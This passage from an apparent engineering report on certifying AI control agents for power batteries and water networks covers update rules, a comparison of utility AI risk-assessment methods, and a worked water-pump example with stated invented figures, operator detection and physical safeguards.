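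The specification also needs a rule for updates. The FAA requires at least an assessment of how any modification affects the aircraft's existing safety case. The response can be as brief as a statement that the old evidence still applies or as extensive as a new plan for showing compliance. For the battery agent, a change to a screen layout might need only the brief statement. A new model, new instructions or a new data source would require repeating the 3.4 million simulated decisions, followed by a month in shadow mode and three months at 250 megawatts.

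Each such update would take nearly five months, so the company could accept perhaps one a year. It can install an urgent security fix at once and run the batteries on the fallback controller during the tests.

### How published methods compare

Most methods for assessing AI risk at utilities rank uses of AI but don't include failure rates. Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector* (2026), ask seven yes-or-no questions about a system, such as whether it uses live data, is a black box or could cause more than local harm. They applied the questions to six systems and varied the weight of each question using the opinions of six experts. An agent that controls the grid's layout by itself ranked riskiest in every simulation.

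The method is quick, which matters if a regulator has thousands of systems to sort. But a battery agent that issues a harmful command every week would get the same seven answers as one that issues a harmful command every decade. With equal weights, using private data also counts as much as the potential for widespread harm. Heymann and colleagues deliberately set no fixed cut-offs and say future work should quantify the risks better.

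Stewart and colleagues rate what could happen if an AI system failed or were attacked on a colour scale from green to red, and they rate autonomous grid control red. They rate the consequences of not using AI as only "moderate" for autonomous control but "high" for fault detection. By their ratings, a utility would have more reason to start with fault detection than with an agent like this one.

Parhizkar and Haghighat Manesh, in *Managing Risks of AI Tools in Power Utilities*, propose screening, risk classes and phased adoption, with stronger controls for operational uses. A company could use any of these methods to identify its few highest-risk systems, then write a numerical specification for each. Al-Refai and colleagues come closest to describing what such a specification should measure. They want power-system agents judged on how often they act unsafely, how severe the violations are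 and how they handle rare events.

### A water network

The arithmetic also works for an agent that runs a town's water pumps, but storage changes the numbers. This example is inferred from how such networks work, and its figures are invented. Suppose the town's tank holds 12 hours of supply. If the agent wrongly stops the pumps, customers notice nothing until the tank is nearly empty, so operators have hours to find the mistake.

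With that much time, a detailed analysis might justify assuming that operators miss 1% of harmful commands instead of 10%. If the water company allowed 0.001 supply interruptions a year and kept the other assumptions from step 3, the agent could issue about one harmful command a year. The evidence needed would fall from 33 years to 3.3 years.

Time helps only if someone can see the problem. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 80%, the agent and the check may both treat the tank as nearly full, and the operators may not notice the error until the taps run dry. If every mistake shared by the agent and the check also misled the operators, the evidence needed would rise again to about 300 years, almost as much as for the grid. A separate float switch that sounds an alarm when the water is low would fix this cheaply.

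Storage gives no such protection against unsafe water. If the agent adds too much of a treatment chemical, the tank may dilute it at first, but a long overdose can contaminate the whole tank, and restarting a pump won't fix that. CISA lists process models that drift over time among the risks of AI in industrial control, and a slow drift in dosing could go on for days before anyone noticed. Pressure can also change too fast for operators to respond. Suddenly closing a large valve or stopping a pump can send out a pressure wave that bursts a pipe within seconds.

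A water company would therefore need separate limits for interrupted supply, water quality and pressure. It could measure interruptions in customer-hours and rely heavily on its operators to stop them. For chemicals, it could fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount at normal flow, with a switch that stops the pump when the flow drops. Slow-closing valves would likewise limit pressure waves, whatever the agent commanded.
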